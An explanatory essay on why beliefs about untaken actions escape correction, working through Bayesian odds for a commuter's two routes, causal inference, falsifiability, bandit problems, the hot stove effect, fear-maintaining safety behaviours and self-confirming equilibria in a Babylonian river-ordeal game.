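# Counterfactual predictions and falsifiability: why beliefs about actions not taken escape correction

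## Which beliefs observation can correct, and which it cannot

A counterfactual prediction is a statement about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Computer programs that learn by acting make such predictions all the time, as people do, because choosing among actions requires some idea of what each would lead to. The learner then sees the result of only the action it took. It can therefore be wrong about every action it avoids even if it is right about everything it sees, and more experience of the same kind will not correct the error. Statisticians, economists, philosophers of science and computer scientists have all met this problem, under different names.

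The standard theory of learning from evidence is Bayesian. A learner starts with degrees of belief in several hypotheses and shifts them according to how well each predicted what happened. The theory gives a strong guarantee against lasting error, but only for predictions that observation eventually tests.

### A commuter with two routes

A commuter can drive to work over a bridge (action A) or through a tunnel (action B), and she observes whether she arrives on time. She has two hypotheses about the roads. A *hypothesis* is a complete account of how observations arise, including what would follow each possible action. Under the "slow tunnel" hypothesis, the bridge gets her to work on time on 80 per cent of days and the tunnel on 30 per cent. Under the "fast tunnel" hypothesis, the bridge figure is still 80 per cent, but the tunnel figure is 95 per cent. Her *prior*, the weights she gives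 the hypotheses before considering the evidence, is nine to one in favour of the slow tunnel, perhaps because a neighbour once complained about the tunnel. Her *posterior* is the weights she gives them afterwards.

The tunnel's chance of getting her there on time, averaged over her prior, is 36.5 per cent, so she takes the bridge. Her *policy*, the rule that determines which action she takes after each history of actions and observations, is to take the bridge every time.

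A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might think, "If I take the tunnel tomorrow, I will be late." This is a *conditional prediction*, which states what she will observe if she takes a given action and is made before she decides whether to take it. If she takes the bridge and later thinks, "Had I taken the tunnel this morning, I would have been late," she is making a *counterfactual prediction*, which is about an action she did not take. A conditional prediction whose condition never comes true is an *untested prediction*, because it is never checked against an observation. Her beliefs about the bridge are *on-policy* because they concern what follows the actions she takes, and her beliefs about the tunnel are *off-policy*.

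The belief that the tunnel is slow is also a *self-confirming belief*, one that leads to actions whose results never contradict it. Such a belief can be true, and the tunnel may really be slow. She could find out by *exploration*, which means taking an action to learn from it even though another looks better now. Exploring would probably make her late. If the tunnel sometimes floods with cars inside, the result could be far worse, because a single trip could put her in a *trap*, a situation, such as death, that she cannot leave and that holds little or no reward.

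### Bayes' rule and the limit on total loss

For two hypotheses, Bayes' rule has a convenient form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observations under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Suppose the commuter also considers a "bad bridge" hypothesis, under which she arrives on time on only 60 per cent of the days she takes the bridge. She crosses it 100 times and is on time 80 times. The likelihood ratio in favour of the 80 per cent hypothesis is (0.8/0.6)^80 × (0.2/0.4)^20, or about 9,400. If she had started with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the bad bridge hypothesis, her odds would now be about 94 to 1 against it.

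This correction has a general form, and *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) contains a short derivation of it. The measure of error is the *log loss*: minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. A Bayesian mixture predicts with an average of its hypotheses' probabilities, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior. Over a whole sequence of observations x, the probability ξ(x) that the mixture gives is the sum of w·ρ(x) over all its hypotheses, where w is the prior weight of the hypothesis ρ. A sum of such terms is never smaller than any one of them. Taking logarithms therefore gives, for every hypothesis in the mixture,

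−log ξ(x) ≤ log(1/w) − log ρ(x)

So the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one tenth, the excess is at most 3.3 bits. Persistently bad predictors lose their influence for the same reason. Each bit of log loss by which one hypothesis falls behind another halves its odds against the other, and ten bits divide them by 1,024, so with enough evidence the learner overcomes a poor prior.

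Suppose the commuter crosses the bridge a thousand times and arrives on time on 800 of those days. The probability of that exact record is 0.8^800 × 0.2^200 under both the slow-tunnel and fast-tunnel hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her odds are still nine to one, as they were on the first morning, and more crossings would not change them.

The likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each day, and each factor compares the probabilities of that day's observation *given the action she took that day*. The probabilities of her own choices cancel because her policy depends only on her past actions and observations. On a day she takes the bridge, the factor doesn't depend on what either hypothesis predicts about the tunnel. If two hypotheses agree on-policy, their odds therefore never change, however much they disagree off-policy.

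None of this violates the bound. On the bridge days, the mixture's log loss exactly equals that of each hypothesis. If the tunnel is fast, the commuter's estimate for it is wrong by 58.5 percentage points, but the error adds nothing to her log loss because her predictions about the tunnel are never scored. The error does cause about fifteen avoidable late arrivals in every hundred days.

A few trips through the tunnel could quickly change her belief. One punctual arrival would lower the odds against the tunnel being fast from 9 to 1 to 2.8 to 1, and a second would bring them just below even. After a third, she would give the tunnel an 81 per cent chance of getting her to work on time, slightly better than the bridge. A late arrival on the first trip, which happens one time in twenty even if the tunnel is fast, would instead raise the odds to 126 to 1. But she has to make these trips while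 the bridge still looks better, so if she takes the route that looks best each morning, she will never try the tunnel.

The example is mild because neither hypothesis is strange. A hypothesis could match every observation the agent will ever make and still be wildly false about everything else, which leaves room for hypotheses that exploit this lack of correction. Theorems showing that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge on the truth generally cover only predictions along the path the agent actually follows.

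### When the condition comes true, and when it cannot

A prediction that is off-policy today can still be tested later if the person eventually takes the action it is conditional on. If the city closes the bridge on Friday and the commuter has to use the tunnel, she can then check what she predicted about the tunnel on Monday, as she could any other forecast.

But if the bridge never closes, she never takes the tunnel, even though it is open every morning. Only her own policy keeps her from the evidence. She could get it by trying the tunnel, so the dispute is over how much is lost by exploring and who bears the loss.

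Even that remedy cannot correct a belief about *last Monday*, because no later trip can take place on that Monday, in that traffic. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this obstacle the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a name still in use. In his notation, u is a unit (a person, a plot of land, a room), t is a treatment and c is the alternative. Y_t(u) is the response one would observe if u received t, and Y_c(u) is the response one would observe if the same u received c. The effect of t on u is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe this effect, because nobody can observe both responses on the same unit.

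Holland's clearest example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. No one can ever observe the test score the child would have had that year under the standard programme. Similarly, in the textbook passage *8.2 Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce receives the standard treatment and lives for another four years, and her doctors never learn that she would have lived only one more year with new surgery. Holland argues that even flicking a light switch and seeing a dark room light up shows the switch's effect only because we assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. If the light had been going on and off by itself all evening, one flick would show very little.

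Holland describes two ways around the problem. Scientists in a laboratory assume that a unit's response to c does not depend on when they measure it, and that receiving c earlier does not change the unit's response to t. They can then apply c, measure, apply t and measure again. Statisticians instead estimate the average effect over a population, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), by giving t to some members and c to others. Holland acknowledges that both methods depend on assumptions that no one can test. The commuter who tries the tunnel on Tuesday to learn about Monday is using the first method, so the strength of her conclusion depends on her reason for thinking the two days are alike.

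### What "falsifiable" means for an action not taken

The commuter's belief about the tunnel is falsifiable in the established sense of the word. Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, restates the criterion he had proposed half a century earlier for telling empirical science from everything else. A theory is falsifiable if and only if it has at least one potential falsifier, meaning a statement that conflicts with the theory and describes an event that is logically possible to observe. The statement need not be true. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because it conflicts with the claim that a black swan stood in a certain Vienna park one morning in May 1934, even though Popper notes that there was no such swan. "All human actions are egotistic" is not, because a believer can find a hidden selfish motive behind any kindness. The criterion is purely logical, so a theory can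 meet it even if nobody can carry out the test in practice. Popper also separates it from the question of whether a refutation is ever conclusive (he thinks it never is).

"If I take the tunnel tomorrow, I will be late" meets that standard even if she never takes the tunnel, because taking it and arriving early would contradict the prediction. A prediction can therefore be falsifiable in Popper's sense and never be tested, however many possible observations would contradict it. (The commuter's full hypotheses give only probabilities, so a single arrival shifts the odds on them rather than refuting them.) Her belief about last Monday is even harder to correct. She took the bridge that day, so no observable event conflicts with the belief unless she adds a premise about how last Monday resembled some other day.

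Jessica Taylor, who writes on decision theory, calls a statement falsifiable by an agent if, were it false, the agent could adopt some policy that would show it to be false. "If I do A, I will see O" is falsifiable because doing A would expose the error. The same is true of "If I do B, I will see P", with B as the test. A finite conjunction of falsifiable statements is also falsifiable, since a false conjunction has at least one false part. An agent can therefore hold a falsifiable belief about the results of both actions even though it will take only one, because it could take either. Someone who has no way to strike a match cannot, in this sense, falsify the claim that the match would light if struck.

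The argument is sound, but it shows only that some policy would expose each false belief about the tunnel, and the commuter's own policy does not. Taylor's definition establishes that the agent can obtain the evidence, which distinguishes the open tunnel from last Monday, but leaves open whether the agent ever will.

In *Comments on A critical agential account of free will, causation, and physics*, the discussion under Taylor's essay, a reader raised a different objection, arguing that agents in a fully deterministic universe can still refute theories by dropping two weights and watching them land together. In the reader's view, falsifiability requires only a hypothetical ("if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false"), not that anyone *could* have run the experiment, so counterfactuals are basic and agency is not. Taylor thought this version and her own nearly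 equivalent. More importantly for the commuter, she conceded that it makes no sense to test a theory's counterfactual predictions about a single situation. Agents can refute a theory by setting up many situations across time and space and assuming that they are symmetrical, "but it requires extra assumptions". This is Holland's laboratory solution, reached from philosophy. The dispute over agency remains open, but settling it either way would not change the commuter's odds.

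### How far general laws reach

This argument may seem too broad. Hardly anyone has held a hand in a fire for several seconds, but everyone knows what would happen. People learn general laws from what they do and see, and those laws also cover actions they have avoided.

*The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, by the economists Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), models how people form beliefs about paths not taken. In the model, a hypothesis can be any rule or analogy that bears on how history unfolds. The agent takes the hypotheses that actual history has not refuted and that also apply to the imagined history, and adds up their weights. Many hypotheses apply to the hand in the fire, such as the rule that objects put in fire burn, and nearly all of them imply the same outcome. If the American government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, some surviving rules and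 precedents imply that the crisis would have passed, while others imply that it would have come anyway. Nothing has ever tested any rule about a world without gravity, so every such rule is unrefuted and keeps whatever arbitrary weight it started with. The same is largely true of the commuter's two figures for the tunnel.

In this model, a belief about an action not taken can also change after the chance to take it has passed. For example, a student called John studies for an exam instead of going to a party, and then fails. His failure is evidence against the exam being easy or John being good at the subject, so observers now have more reason to think he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

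Observing the tried action can therefore support a belief about the untried one, but only through hypotheses that connect the two, and that connection comes from the prior. Suppose the commuter is new in town and knows that each route is equally likely to be good (on time on 80 per cent of days) or poor (on time on 40 per cent). She crosses the bridge ten times and is on time eight times, which favours a good bridge by about 28 to 1. Her belief about the tunnel should now depend on how she thought the two routes were related before her first trip.

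| Her prior assumption about the routes | Chance of a good tunnel at the start | After ten bridge trips |
|---|---|---|
| Both depend on the same city traffic, so they are good or poor together | 50% | 97% |
| They have nothing to do with each other | 50% | 50% |
| Drivers who leave one crowd the other, so exactly one is good | 50% | 3% |

All three assumptions give any record of bridge trips exactly the same probability, so bridge trips cannot show which one is right, even though they move her from even odds to near certainty under two of them. She might look to other towns where people have tried both a bridge and a tunnel. Their experience would be good evidence if her town is like theirs, but her bridge trips cannot settle whether their tunnel results apply to her town.

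The belief that fire would burn a hand never put in it rests on an assumption that no sensible person disputes. Things of every description have burned, so an exception for one particular hand would be arbitrary. That exception would still fit every past observation, and we can disregard it only because its prior probability is tiny. The objection that we can learn about untried actions from tried ones therefore succeeds when the untried action closely resembles many tried ones, and it weakens as the resemblance does. Most decisions that people argue about are probably closer to the Lehman Brothers case than to the fire case.

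### Which predictions get a score

How many of its predictions a learner can check depends on how it gets its data. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner takes actions and receives rewards, so it influences which data it sees. It sees only the reward for the action it took, so it cannot check its predictions about the other actions on that occasion. If its policy stops choosing an action, it can no longer check its predictions about that action.

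In *predictive training*, the learner's score depends on how well it predicts data that its predictions did not influence. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* describes a predictor that also chooses actions. At each step it picks an action y based on the symbols so far, the next symbol x arrives, and the loss depends on both x and y. If x would have been the same whatever the predictor picked, and the table of losses is known, then observing x determines the loss for *every* action it might have picked. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home and gets wet knows how much it would have helped, since carrying it does not affect the rain.

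The commuter could correct her beliefs about both routes if the radio reported both journey times every morning. Predictive training does not always provide such complete feedback. A program trained to predict the entries in her diary would see a thousand bridge days and no tunnel days. It would be scored on every entry, but never on what it would predict after the words "took the tunnel today". This omission results from the commuter's choices, whereas in reinforcement learning it would result from the program's own, but the prediction is untested in both cases.

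### Why imagining the other route adds no evidence

The commuter cannot observe the tunnel, but she could work out what would have happened there on each of the thousand days and add the answers to her records as if she had seen them. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, in their model, she gains nothing by learning from the longer list if she is logically omniscient, meaning that she has considered every hypothesis from the outset and missed none of its consequences.

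To prove this, suppose she is certain that the other path would have led to an outcome in some set Y₀, and she adds this to her data. The addition could change her predictions only by eliminating a hypothesis that still carries weight. Such a hypothesis would have to fit the actual history and allow an outcome outside Y₀ on the other path. But if any hypothesis like that carried weight, she would not have been certain of Y₀. So the imagined observation eliminates no such hypothesis, and her predictions stay the same. The economists compare this to a theorem in logic that any lemma can be removed from a proof by arguing directly from whatever proved the lemma. They expect a similar result for probabilistic counterfactuals, under reasonable assumptions.

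They also point out that an agent has no counterfactual beliefs if each of its hypotheses is a single, fully specified history of the world, because the actual history rules out every hypothesis in which things went differently. They call such an agent Bayesian. The commuter is Bayesian in a broader sense, and this result doesn't apply to her, because each of her hypotheses covers both routes and her choice of route doesn't rule any of them out.

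Real people are not logically omniscient, so working through an imagined case may bring to mind a regularity they had overlooked or show them that their weights make no sense. Di Tillio and colleagues allow for this, but they also warn that people may fill in the imagined outcomes to suit political views they already hold, then cite those outcomes in support of the views. In either case, the exercise changes the person's assumptions without adding any evidence.

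The theorem concerns an agent that predicts what comes next on the path it is already on. An agent making a decision has to compare paths before taking any of them. To choose sensibly, a pedestrian at the kerb needs both "if I cross now, the car will hit me" and "if I wait, I will be safe". The commuter likewise needs her estimate of 36.5 per cent for the tunnel every morning, because at 85 per cent she would take the tunnel. But as long as she acts on her estimate, she avoids the tunnel and will not find out whether the estimate is right.

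## The two-armed bandit: giving up on the better option too early

The commuter starts out prejudiced against the tunnel and never tries it. But a learner with an open mind can try the uncertain option and still end up avoiding it for good, on very little evidence. The standard setting for studying this is the *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. A player chooses between two or more machines with different chances of paying out. He sees only the result of the machine he plays, and he wants as many payouts as possible.

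### Leaving a machine that pays 60 per cent

Suppose a player has two machines to choose from. He knows that the first pays out on half of all pulls. The second pays out on 60 per cent of pulls, but he doesn't know this and starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. He considers only the next pull, and he stays with the unknown machine as long as he estimates its rate at one half or more.

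After s payouts and f blanks, Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives an estimated payout rate of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Before the first pull this is one half, so he tries the machine. The estimate stays at or above one half as long as s is at least as large as f, so he leaves the first time the blanks outnumber the payouts. After that he plays only the known machine, which gives him no evidence about the other, so his estimate never changes and he never goes back.

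The number of payouts minus the number of blanks is a *random walk*. It starts at zero, and each pull moves it up by one with probability 0.6 or down by one with probability 0.4. The player abandons the better machine if the walk ever reaches −1. Let r be the probability that the walk ever gets from its present level to the level one below. The next pull takes it there at once with probability 0.4. With probability 0.6 the walk rises instead, and then it has to fall by one level twice, which has probability r × r. Therefore

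r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The better machine pays 60 per cent of the time, so the walk rises by an average of 20 every hundred pulls and climbs without limit in the long run. This rules out r = 1, which would make the walk certain to fall to every level, however low, so r must be 2/3. A player who tries the better machine with no prejudice against it and updates his beliefs correctly will therefore abandon it for good two times out of three.

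If the unknown machine pays only 40 per cent of the time, the equation becomes r = 0.6 + 0.4r², with solutions 1 and 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so r must be 1 and the player is certain to leave. The table compares the two cases.

| When he leaves | Estimate he keeps | Probability if the true rate is 60% | Probability if the true rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pull 1 (one blank) | 33% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
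| After pull 3 (one payout, two blanks) | 40% | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| After pull 5 (two payouts, three blanks) | 43% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Later | 44% to just under 50% | 12.5% | 18.7% |
| Ever | | 66.7% | 100% |

In every row, the figure for the better machine is two thirds of the figure for the worse one. Whenever he leaves, he has seen exactly one more blank than payouts. Each payout paired with a blank has the same probability under both rates, so only the extra blank distinguishes the rates, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. However long he has played, the evidence when he leaves favours the 40 per cent machine over the 60 per cent machine by only 3 to 2, and those odds don't change afterwards.

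A player who overrates a 40 per cent machine keeps pulling it and learns his mistake from the results. On average he leaves after five pulls, having lost half a payout compared with playing the known machine. A player who underrates a 60 per cent machine stops pulling it, and loses an average of 100 payouts over the next thousand pulls without seeing any sign of the loss. This asymmetry depends on the player being able to act on his optimism, because he tests it by acting on it.

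The same problem can arise when the player knows neither machine's rate. Suppose he tries each machine once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average payout so far. If the 60 per cent machine pays nothing and the 50 per cent machine pays, which happens one time in five, he never plays the better machine again. Its average stays at zero, and the other machine's average can never fall to zero because it has paid once.

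### Why a far-sighted player can make the same mistake

The probability is as high as two thirds because the player is so impatient that he may quit after a single blank. If he waited until the blanks outnumbered the payouts by ten, he would abandon the 60 per cent machine with probability (2/3)^10, or about 1.7 per cent. But he would take an average of fifty pulls to give up on a 40 per cent machine, at a cost of five payouts.

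The economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974, in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, that even a player who weighs these costs perfectly may end up with the worse machine. Rothschild's player is a shop that can charge either of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. It plans over an endless future, taking into account what it will learn from each sale or refusal. Under the optimal plan, the shop eventually settles on one price for ever, and there is a positive probability that it is the less profitable one. Two shops with identical customers can therefore end up charging different prices permanently.

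The reason is discounting, which means giving later payouts less weight than earlier ones. Suppose each pull of delay reduces a payout's value by 1 per cent, perhaps because the casino has a 1 per cent chance of closing after every pull. All the pulls after the next one are then together worth as much as 99 immediate pulls.

Now suppose the far-sighted player starts with the same uniform prior and gets four blanks in a row from the unknown machine. He estimates its rate at one sixth, so a fifth pull would earn him, on average, a third of a payout less than a pull of the known machine. The information from that fifth pull is worth at most what he would gain if it revealed the unknown machine's exact rate. That rate has only a 1 in 32 chance of being above one half, and knowing it would gain him 1/384 of a payout per pull, averaged over all the rates he considers possible. Over the discounted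 future, that adds up to about 0.26 payouts, which is less than the third he would give up, so he should leave the unknown machine.

A 60 per cent machine starts with four blanks 2.6 per cent of the time, so the optimal player abandons it at least that often. A more patient player would hold out through a longer run of blanks. But as long as he discounts at all, the total value of information has a limit, and each further blank makes it less likely that the information will be of any use. The cost of another pull rises towards half a payout at the same time. Some run of blanks is therefore long enough to make leaving the right choice, and a good machine can produce that run. A player who didn't discount would accept any finite cost for even a small chance of a permanent gain. (Some exploration methods guarantee that the player keeps returning to the neglected machine, and he pays for the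 guarantee in pulls that look wasted.)

### The hot stove effect

A cat that has burned itself on a hot stove won't jump on a hot stove again, but it won't jump on a cold one either, as Fujikawa points out in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*. The image gave its name to the argument Denrell and March (2001) made in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, that learning from trial and error is enough to make people and organisations cautious and resistant to change. Observers often attribute these traits to personality or culture instead. But people who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly will be biased against any option that looks worse at first than it really is, as risky or unfamiliar options often do.

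The player leaves his machine completely, but the effect also occurs when a learner merely takes fewer samples after a bad start. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers such a learner, like a firm that prefers graduates of one university but still hires a few from another. Suppose that payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average was positive, but only one more if it was negative. Ten new observations shrink an initial average of +1 to an expected 1/6, while a single one shrinks an initial average of −1 only to an expected −2/3. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of them are below zero. The bias is stronger when payoffs are more variable, which helps to explain why people underestimate risky options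 most. It fades as samples accumulate, whereas a player who has left gets no new samples to correct his estimate.

This learner takes a plain average and ignores how small the sample is. A Bayesian learner accounts for sample size, and Denrell proves that Bayesian beliefs have no bias on average. But when payoffs and prior are both normal, most Bayesian learners still end up with estimates below the prior mean if they sample more after a good start than after a bad one.

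In the slot-machine example, players' beliefs are well calibrated overall, yet every permanent mistake about which machine is better comes from underestimating the unknown one. Suppose many short-sighted players each face an unknown machine whose rate was drawn at random between 0 and 100 per cent. About 69 per cent of them eventually leave, with an average estimate of 36 per cent, which is also the average true rate of the machines they abandoned. The other 31 per cent stay for ever and learn their machine's true rate, which averages 81 per cent. The average estimate across all players is therefore exactly 50 per cent, where they all started. But about 28 per cent of the abandoned machines were better than the known one, whereas nobody stays for ever with a machine that is worse.

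Denrell notes that researchers have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and why executives take the risks they do. These patterns fit the theory, but they could also arise because people dislike risk or pay more attention to bad news. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that changes only what people get to see.

### BeanFest: learning which beans to eat

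Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, ran such an experiment with a computer game called BeanFest. In the first version, 88 students had to survive by eating beans, which varied in shape and number of speckles. Each of 36 beans appeared three times. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy, eating a bad one removed 10, and every turn used up one unit. Players saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. Afterwards the students sorted the beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 per cent of the good ones. Guessing would have got 50 per cent right.

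The psychologists also tested whether the bad beans were learned better simply because they made a stronger impression. They gave 208 students a version with points in place of energy, and showed half of them what effect each bean they turned down would have had. They could do this because they had fixed every bean's value in advance, whereas nobody can look up the test score that Holland's schoolchild would have had under the other programme. If bad outcomes commanded more attention, the students with full information should still have learned the bad beans better, but they learned both kinds equally well. Students who saw only the results of their own choices learned the bad beans much better, whether the instructions described the task as winning points or as avoiding losses.

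Two further experiments changed how willing people were to take a chance. In one, some of the 137 students gained 10 points for a good bean and lost 2 for a bad one, while the rest gained 2 and lost 10. The first group accepted 73 per cent of the beans, compared with 63 per cent for the second, and showed a smaller gap between good and bad beans at the end. The same pattern appeared in the other experiment, which used a gain-focused game and mazes in which an animal looked for food to encourage students.

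The last experiment planted a false belief directly. Seventy-five students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, that described round beans with few speckles as either good or bad. Students wrongly told that these beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as much as students who had been correctly warned. Students wrongly told that the beans were bad mostly avoided them through all fifteen encounters and still misjudged them at the end. The note had to be convincing, since in an earlier study with a milder tip, the effect appeared only among the roughly half of participants who acted on it at first.

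A simulated neural network, which has no emotions, made the same error. When it learned from every bean, it classified all of them correctly. When it learned only from the beans it "ate", it still identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70 per cent of the good ones. This is strong evidence that missing feedback is enough to produce the gap.

Missing feedback doesn't explain all human pessimism, though. Showing students the outcomes they had passed up removed the error about beans they had already encountered, but they still tended to judge unfamiliar beans as bad when these were equally similar to known good and known bad ones. The network showed no such tendency once Fazio and colleagues allowed for what it had failed to learn. Fazio and colleagues also suspect that full feedback is uncommon outside situations like teaching, where an instructor can correct every answer.

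### Precautions that protect a fear

A student who refuses a bean usually sees no result, whereas someone who takes a precaution against a danger sees that nothing bad happened. That result may still be useless as evidence. Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, studied this with mild fear in the laboratory. They paired a neutral signal with electric shocks until participants expected a shock whenever it appeared, and taught them to prevent shocks by pressing a button. Then they presented the signal repeatedly without shocks, a procedure called *extinction* that normally removes the fear. During this phase, one group could press the button and a control group could not.

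When the experimenters presented the signal with no button available, the control group expected a shock less than before, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with fear, had also fallen. The group with the button still rated a shock as likely and still showed strong skin responses. In Bayesian terms, a participant who presses the button expects no shock whether the signal is harmless or it is dangerous and the button works, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the commuter's bridge crossings. Lovibond and colleagues compare this to patients in exposure therapy who face a feared situation but keep a small protective habit, and so credit the habit with their safety.

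Later studies of such habits have had mixed results, and the strength of the protection seems to matter. In both experiments in *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, a precaution that ruled out the threat stopped participants from learning that the danger had passed, while one that only reduced the threat did so inconsistently. This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts, because under partial protection a dangerous signal would still sometimes be followed by harm, so the absence of harm is evidence that the signal is safe.

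Precautions may also create fear where there was none. In *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs* (van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues, 2022), about a quarter of the participants who took precautions against a harmless signal came to expect more threat from it, compared with almost none of the controls. *The degree of safety behaviors to a safety stimulus*, by Wong, Van Dis and colleagues, also reports an increase, though a small one. Missing evidence alone can't explain this, since it would leave the belief unchanged, as it does for the slot-machine player. People probably credit the precaution with their safety and infer that there must have been something to guard against.

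Correcting the belief may not be enough to end the avoidance either. Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that people kept using an easy avoidance response even after extinction had reduced their fear. When a precaution takes almost no effort, a person has little reason to find out whether it is still necessary.

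## The river ordeal: how a false belief about unseen events survives rational learning

The commuter and the slot-machine player each missed the evidence because of their own choices. When several people interact, one person's caution can also keep someone else from seeing it. The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine study such a case in *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2006), which starts from a law of ancient Babylon. They call any objectively false belief a superstition, and they ask which superstitions can last among people who learn rationally and care about the future.

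### The law and the game

The second law in the Code of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, requires a man accused of wrongdoing to leap into the river. If he sinks, his accuser takes his house. If he escapes unhurt, the accuser is put to death and the accused takes the accuser's house. Töyräänvuori's *Trial by Water through the Ages* traces such ordeals to Near Eastern texts of the Middle Bronze Age (2200–1550 BC). Fudenberg and Levine interpret the law as resting on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. They model it with a game only loosely based on Babylonian practice.

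A suspect moves first, and either commits a crime or refrains. If he refrains, the game ends and both players get 0. If he commits the crime, the only witness has to accuse someone. She can name the culprit or falsely name an enemy, and whoever she names goes into the river. If that person survives, the witness dies.

Suppose that dying is a loss of 10, the crime is worth 4 to the suspect, and a false accusation is worth 2 to the witness. The river drowns 70 per cent of the people who enter it, guilty or not. (Fudenberg and Levine require only that both benefits be smaller than the loss from dying times the chance of drowning, which is 7 here.) The witness correctly believes that 70 per cent of the guilty drown, but she also believes that the innocent never do.

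| The witness's choice | Average payoff she expects | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Name the culprit | −3 | −3 |
| Name an enemy | −8 | −1 |

She therefore names the culprit. A suspect who expects this would get an average of 4 − 7 = −3 from the crime, so he doesn't commit it. If the witness knew the truth, she would lie, the suspect would gain 4, and the law would deter nobody.

As long as people act on the belief, crimes are rare. After the occasional crime, the witness names the culprit, and she sees guilty people drown about as often as she expected. She never sees what the river does to an innocent person, which is the only thing she is wrong about.

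### Self-confirming and Nash equilibrium

The *path of play* is the sequence of moves the players actually make. Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) defined a *self-confirming equilibrium* as one in which each player's strategy is the best response to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. The beliefs may be wrong about anything off the path, just as the commuter may be wrong about the tunnel.

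The more familiar *Nash equilibrium* requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others would really do, including in situations that never arise in play. Each player acts as if he knew what would happen if he alone behaved differently.

A simpler superstition, also from *Superstition and Rational Learning*, separates the two concepts. Suppose there is no witness and no river, and people believe that lightning strikes every criminal dead. In fact it kills 1 per cent of people, criminal or not. The game tree has two branches:

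- If the suspect refrains, he gets −0.1 on average, and he knows it.
- If he commits the crime, he expects 4 − 10 = −6, but would really get 4 − 0.1 = 3.9.

He refrains from crime because that is the best response to his belief, so he never sees what lightning does to criminals. "No crime" is therefore a self-confirming equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the best response to how lightning really behaves is to commit the crime.

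Why, then, would a lawgiver bother with witnesses and rivers, if a story about lightning deters crime just as well and costs nothing?

### Why people test the lightning and leave the river alone

Fudenberg and Levine answer by modelling a large population in which young players replace old ones as they retire. Adults teach the young that the norm is true. The young believe it strongly but not with certainty, and their hypotheses include the truth. Each player sees only the outcomes of their own games, updates by Bayes' rule, and experiments whenever the information is worth the expected loss in payoff.

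Suppose a young man gives the lightning story a 90 per cent chance of being true and, as in the casino example, his whole future is worth 99 times the present period. Committing one crime to see what happens would lower his expected payoff by about 4.9. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the story is false, in which case he can gain 4 in every later period, so the information is worth about 39. He therefore commits the crime and almost certainly survives. Most of his contemporaries do the same, and the norm collapses.

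Young people in the river game also try crime. The witnesses name them, most of them drown, and the survivors learn that crime leaves them worse off. Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of each player as a family or a gang, so that a death doesn't erase what the player learned. Suspects correctly believe that the witnesses will name them, so trying crime only confirms the belief.

The witness could expose the false belief by lying, and she may have the same 10 per cent doubt about the river. Lying would leave her 4.3 worse off on average than telling the truth. If the belief turned out to be false, she could gain 2 by lying each time she witnessed another crime. If that happens once in a thousand periods, the information is worth about 0.02, even if a single lie would settle the question. Testing the belief would be worthwhile only if she witnessed a crime in more than one period in five.

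This is why distance from the path of play matters. An error about lightning is one step away because a single crime exposes it, and a potential criminal has the chance to commit one in every period. An error about what happens to innocent people in the river is exposed only if someone commits a crime *and* the witness then lies. Because the suspects behave well, the witness has no reason to find out whether her belief is true.

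However, a false belief can be corrected even if it concerns a move that rarely happens. In a third version of the game, there is no river, and the authorities punish whoever the witness names. If no crime ever occurs, the witness loses nothing by intending to tell the truth, so "no crime" is a Nash equilibrium. But as soon as a young suspect tries a crime, the witness gains by naming her enemy. She already knows that lying is safe, so she doesn't need to learn anything first. The suspects then find out that crime goes unpunished, and deterrence fails. When there is a river, the witness's fear of it keeps her honest on the rare occasions when she has to speak.

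Fudenberg and Levine call the kind of equilibrium that can survive patient learning *subgame-confirmed*. It must be a Nash equilibrium, and play after any single departure from its path must be at least self-confirming. They prove that, in a class of games that includes the river game, patient learners can settle on the path of any such equilibrium in which players don't randomize.

The theorem shows that the river belief can last, given suitable starting beliefs, but not that it will. The opposite outcome, in which suspects commit crimes and witnesses lie, is also stable. The result depends on crime becoming too rare for witnesses to bother testing the river. For any given degree of patience, this happens if lives are long enough, because the young experiment early.

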